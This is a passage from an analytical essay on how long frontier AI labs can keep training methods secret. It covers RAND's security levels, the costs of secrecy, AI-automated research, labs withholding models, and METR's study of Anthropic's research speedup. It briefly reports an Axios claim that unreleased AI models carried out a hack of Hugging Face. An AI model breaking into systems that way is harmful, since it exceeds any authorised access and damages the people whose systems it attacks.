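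The Rybka case applies better to open-weight models than to closed ones, because rivals can't download a closed model and reverse-engineer it. Even with an open-weight model, the weights reveal less about how its developers trained it than a chess program's instructions reveal about how it plays.

AI methods fall between the algorithms and the bomb in cost. DeepSeek, for example, could test its ideas about reasoning fairly cheaply. A rival that steals a design for a much larger pretraining run is closer to the Soviet position in 1945, because it has avoided some dead ends but still needs the chips, the power and the engineers.

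An AI method could stay secret as long as differential cryptanalysis did only if it left no readable trace in the product and outsiders had no particular reason to look for it. A trick that makes training cheaper could meet both conditions, but it would be harder to stop the people who know it from taking it to a rival. Suppose only ten researchers understand a method, and each has a 5% chance every year of joining a rival. The chance that none of them has done so is 60% after one year, 13% after four, and about one in 3,700 after 16.

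## What would stricter secrecy or AI-run research change?

A lab that wants its secrets to last longer can tell fewer people and restrict what those people do, though this will probably slow its research. AI systems that do research could also make secrets last longer, without any new rules, because fewer employees would need to understand each method.

### RAND's five security levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection for algorithmic insights. Each level is meant to stop a more capable class of attacker and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

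| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their resources for one operation | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Intrusion detection on important devices |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Encrypted laptops, sharing only with teams that need the information |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Code-named compartments, no personal devices, monitoring of staff behaviour |
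| 4 | Most operations by leading intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Strict rules on foreign travel, reporting of relationships, review of publications, searches at exits |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Security clearances, no remote work, one compartment per person, possibly housing on site |

Disloyal employees have far less money than criminal groups, but they appear at level 3 because they already have access.

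The top two levels restrict researchers' private lives because a lab can keep a model's weights on a few guarded servers, but a researcher can give away an idea in conversation. An intelligence agency with a year to work can befriend a researcher at a conference, offer a bribe or get its own candidate hired. Limits on travel and communication give the agency fewer chances to do this. Compartments limit what it gains if it succeeds, since each researcher knows only part of the whole. At level 5, the agency would need a recruit in every compartment to learn everything.

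The RAND study illustrates the effect on daily work with Dr. Chen, an invented researcher who chooses training data and needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on it. In a lab with no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, Chen's manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary. At level 3, someone cleared for the recipe writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the lab logs the transfer. Level 4 requires approval from two people and a hidden mark in the summary that identifies Chen as its recipient.

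At level 5, Chen doesn't even know who works on the recipe and can't follow up with a quick question. The request goes through an administrative office, two researchers write the summary, a security officer checks it, and staff carry it on a storage device to a handover point.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't recommend a level for labs. They think many developers may already meet the first two, and that a company could reach the third while still looking like a normal company. The top two would take years of preparation and probably government help. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) notes that Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with level 2 of RAND's earlier scheme, which covers model weights.

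### What would tighter secrecy cost?

Stricter secrecy would most directly harm a lab by slowing the exchange of ideas among its own researchers. RAND's specialists agreed that the highest security levels would reduce productivity and collaboration, and disagreed only about whether the protection was worth it. But nobody measured the loss. It could be large for a recipe like Magic's, which combines many changes, because a lab that kept architecture, learning methods and data in separate compartments would have few people able to see how those changes worked together.

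Secrecy also leads people to repeat each other's work, although the available measurements come from Hegde and colleagues' study of patents. Two compartments in one lab could likewise waste chip time by testing the same idea, but there are no published figures on how often this happens.

Stricter secrecy could make it harder to recruit researchers, but there is little evidence of this so far. Bostrom expected secretive labs to have trouble attracting researchers who want to publish, and AI Frontiers adds that isolated networks could put off people used to Silicon Valley's open culture. Anthropic withholds its training methods, yet SignalFire's figures suggest it keeps its staff better than OpenAI does. However, high pay may have made up for the lost publications, and no frontier lab is known to have asked its researchers to live on site.

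A lab that hides its methods also gets fewer improvements from outsiders, such as the correction to DeepMind's scaling estimate. Gross measured a similar loss in wartime patents, but his figures cover the loss to everyone, and the original inventor would have benefited from only some of the missing work.

Even a small loss of speed can eventually cancel out a longer lead. Suppose stricter rules lengthen a lab's lead from six months to nine but slow its research by 10%, while a rival's research continues at the old pace. The lab gains three months but then loses 1.2 months every year, so its lead is back to six months after two and a half years. If the rules slow research by a quarter, the gain is gone after one year. A rival that only copied the lab would slow down with it, so strict secrecy makes more sense against imitators than against rivals that do their own research.

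### Why AI-run research could lengthen leads

AI systems already do part of the research at frontier labs. If they come to do most of it, fewer people will know enough about a method to take it elsewhere. Under the earlier assumptions about staff turnover, a method that 30 people can implement takes an average of one year to reach a rival through a job move. If AI agents do the implementation and only five people understand the method, the average is six years.

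This protection could fail because an agent that has read all of a lab's code may explain a method to any employee who asks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal coding assistants could reveal material from compartments to staff who aren't allowed to access them. At level 2 the lab must already control which of its insights it uses as training data, and at level 4 it may use only coding assistants that run on its own machines.

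AI could also produce discoveries faster than departing staff can carry them to rivals. If research speed doubles, a lab makes two years' progress in one, so methods that used to improve threefold a year improve ninefold (3 × 3). A rival six months behind then lacks what used to be a year's worth of discoveries.

| Rival's delay | Extra computation it needs at the old pace | At twice the pace | Months of earlier progress it lacks at twice the pace |
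|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 6 |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 3 times | 12 |
| 9 months | 2.3 times | 5.2 times | 18 |

The lead in months hasn't changed in this table, but a rival with nine months' delay now needs more than five times the leader's computation to train an equally good model. To keep that multiple from growing, rivals would have to learn new methods in half the time. Buck similarly says that when progress is fast, knowing only what the labs knew two months ago might make much of an outside researcher's work irrelevant.

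Finally, a lab may decide not to sell a model that is good at AI research. Rivals then can't study the model, train on its answers, or use it to speed up their own research.

### Rivals have AI too

The opposing argument is that AI helps followers as well as leaders. A rival's agents can test many guesses at once, search a product for clues and turn a rumour into working code. This would shorten the time a rival needs to find a method and put it into practice. AI could also make theft easier. *AI employees sound alarm*, an Axios report (Mills, 2026), attributes a hack of Hugging Face to unreleased AI models.

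The simple model of channels shows how much depends on rediscovery. Without publication, a secret reached a given rival after six months on average. Now suppose that the lab uses its product only internally, and that job moves, leaks and theft fall to a sixth of their old rates because so few people know the method. Suppose also that the lab's progress is twice as fast as before.

| Situation | Deliveries per year | Average wait | Wait in months of earlier progress |
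|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI-run research | 2 | 6 months | 6 |
| AI-run research, rediscovery at the old rate | 0.6 | 19 months | 38 |
| Rivals rediscover twice as fast | 1.1 | 11 months | 21 |
| Rivals rediscover four times as fast | 2.1 | 6 months | 11 |

With these invented numbers, rivals would have to rediscover methods nearly eight times as fast as before to keep the gap in methods from growing. The increase is so large because rediscovery has to make up for all the channels that have nearly closed. Rivals would need a much smaller increase if the lab still sold its best model or its staff talked as freely as before.

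If AI runs the research, a rival's chance of keeping up depends mainly on its chips and the quality of its own AI. A lab with computing power and models similar to the leader's could speed up its rediscovery about as much as the leader speeds up its discoveries, but a small developer with weaker models could not. The top few labs might therefore stay close together while the rest fall behind, as happened under mutual secrecy in the earlier example of two labs and an outsider.

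### Will labs keep their best models to themselves?

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, 11 of them current or former employees of frontier labs. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer on whether labs would release models able to do AI research, ten expected labs to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on governments. By a broader measure, which includes models with advanced coding skills and use by governments, 17 of the 25 expected labs to increasingly reserve such models for internal use.

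The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that a lab would not want to give competitors a tool for catching up. In ten interviews, researchers pointed to the shortage of chips, since a chip that serves customers can't run experiments. One researcher guessed that $100,000 of computation might do AI research that would cost $1 million in salaries. In six interviews, researchers raised the risk that others would copy or misuse the model.

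The main argument against withholding models was also financial. In ten interviews, researchers said that labs need revenue to satisfy investors and can't afford to hold back a model while competitors sell theirs. Three doubted that withholding a model would preserve a lead, because employees move, spies steal and other groups make the same discoveries. Some expected labs to compromise by keeping their largest models to themselves and selling smaller ones distilled from them.

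Field and colleagues did not choose the 182 people they invited at random, so the proportions are weak evidence about AI researchers in general. They also used Claude to sort the answers into categories. The respondents' reasons are more useful than the counts, but they gave them before the models of 2026 existed.

By November 2026, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones, according to Mills. Mills cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, while Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

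In this account, the labs' motive is safety, but the effect on rivals would be much the same as if the labs were protecting a secret. Rivals would still get some clues, because the labs still announce results. For example, when an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, every competitor learned that such a model was possible.

Outsiders cannot reliably find out how many such models exist. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that California requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their risk assessments for internal use, and that the European Union's code of practice also asks how developers use their models. Neither specifies what developers must tell the public. More disclosure could also affect the race between labs. If a lab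 revealed that it had moved much of its computation to internal research, competitors would learn something about its strategy and might feel pressure to do the same.

### How much has research at Anthropic sped up?

The best evidence on AI-run research comes from METR, which studied Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the study. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent just over eleven weeks there. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computation, headcount and AI use.

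METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement, based on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), although other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

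These figures measure capabilities, which also depend on computing power, so they don't show that Anthropic's methods improve twice as fast. Faster work also doesn't mean equally faster progress. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that productivity rose fourfold on average among staff who used Mythos Preview. Progress on the index sped up by much less, perhaps because experiments still take time and chips.

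Despite Anthropic's redactions, METR could publish its main conclusions and say whether a finding depended on redacted material. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that this material includes an analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration. He also quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared, which is mostly measurements and forecasts, such as training compute, scores of internal models and predictions for a future model.

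If the removed evidence was of this kind, Anthropic thinks a rival could benefit from knowing how well Anthropic's research is going, even without knowing its methods. This is plausible because the labs that followed GPT-3 and o1 gained a good deal from knowing what was possible. But Anthropic loses little by removing a harmless figure, so the redactions are a poor guide to how much the information would have helped a rival.

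Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a threshold if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued from METR's public findings that the company had already crossed it. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considered it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed a separate, earlier warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the main threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

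Anthropic's speedup doesn't necessarily lengthen its lead, because its rivals may have sped up too. OpenAI's pretraining loss has also fallen faster since early 2026. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate dropped from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to tests than others do. A third possibility is that Anthropic has accelerated more than its competitors. Its lead should then grow, but there is no sign of that yet in the short leads of 2026.

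### How could outsiders tell that leads were growing?

In May 2026, Buck estimated an insider's advantage at about 2.5 months and expected it to shrink at first, as competition sped up releases, and grow later. If AI-run research put one company solidly ahead, that company could hold models back, and gossip might also stop. The unreleased models that Mills describes could be a sign that this later stage has begun, although the companies seem to be holding them back over safety rather than because they feel comfortably ahead.

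A longer lag between closed labs with similar computation would be the clearest sign that algorithmic leads were growing. Google and Anthropic each took about three and a half months to match GPT-5. If well-funded labs started taking eight months or a year to match each other on several models in a row, a shortage of chips could not explain the delay. A single long lag would be weaker evidence, because any lab can have a failed training run.

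When progress speeds up, the same lag in months means a larger gap in ability, so outsiders should track differences in scores as well as in dates.

Release dates will become less useful if labs keep more models internal for longer, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The acceleration at Anthropic is already easy to miss from outside. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace, but that the internal models rule this out.

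Charnock and colleagues propose that labs report test scores for internal models after each major update, or at least every 90 days. If labs also reported when each model was first used internally, outsiders could measure the lag between labs directly. They could also see whether two labs with AI researchers keep reaching the same level within weeks of each other, before either has announced anything. METR could in principle make this comparison already, since it has staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but either company could remove its confidential figures from anything METR published.
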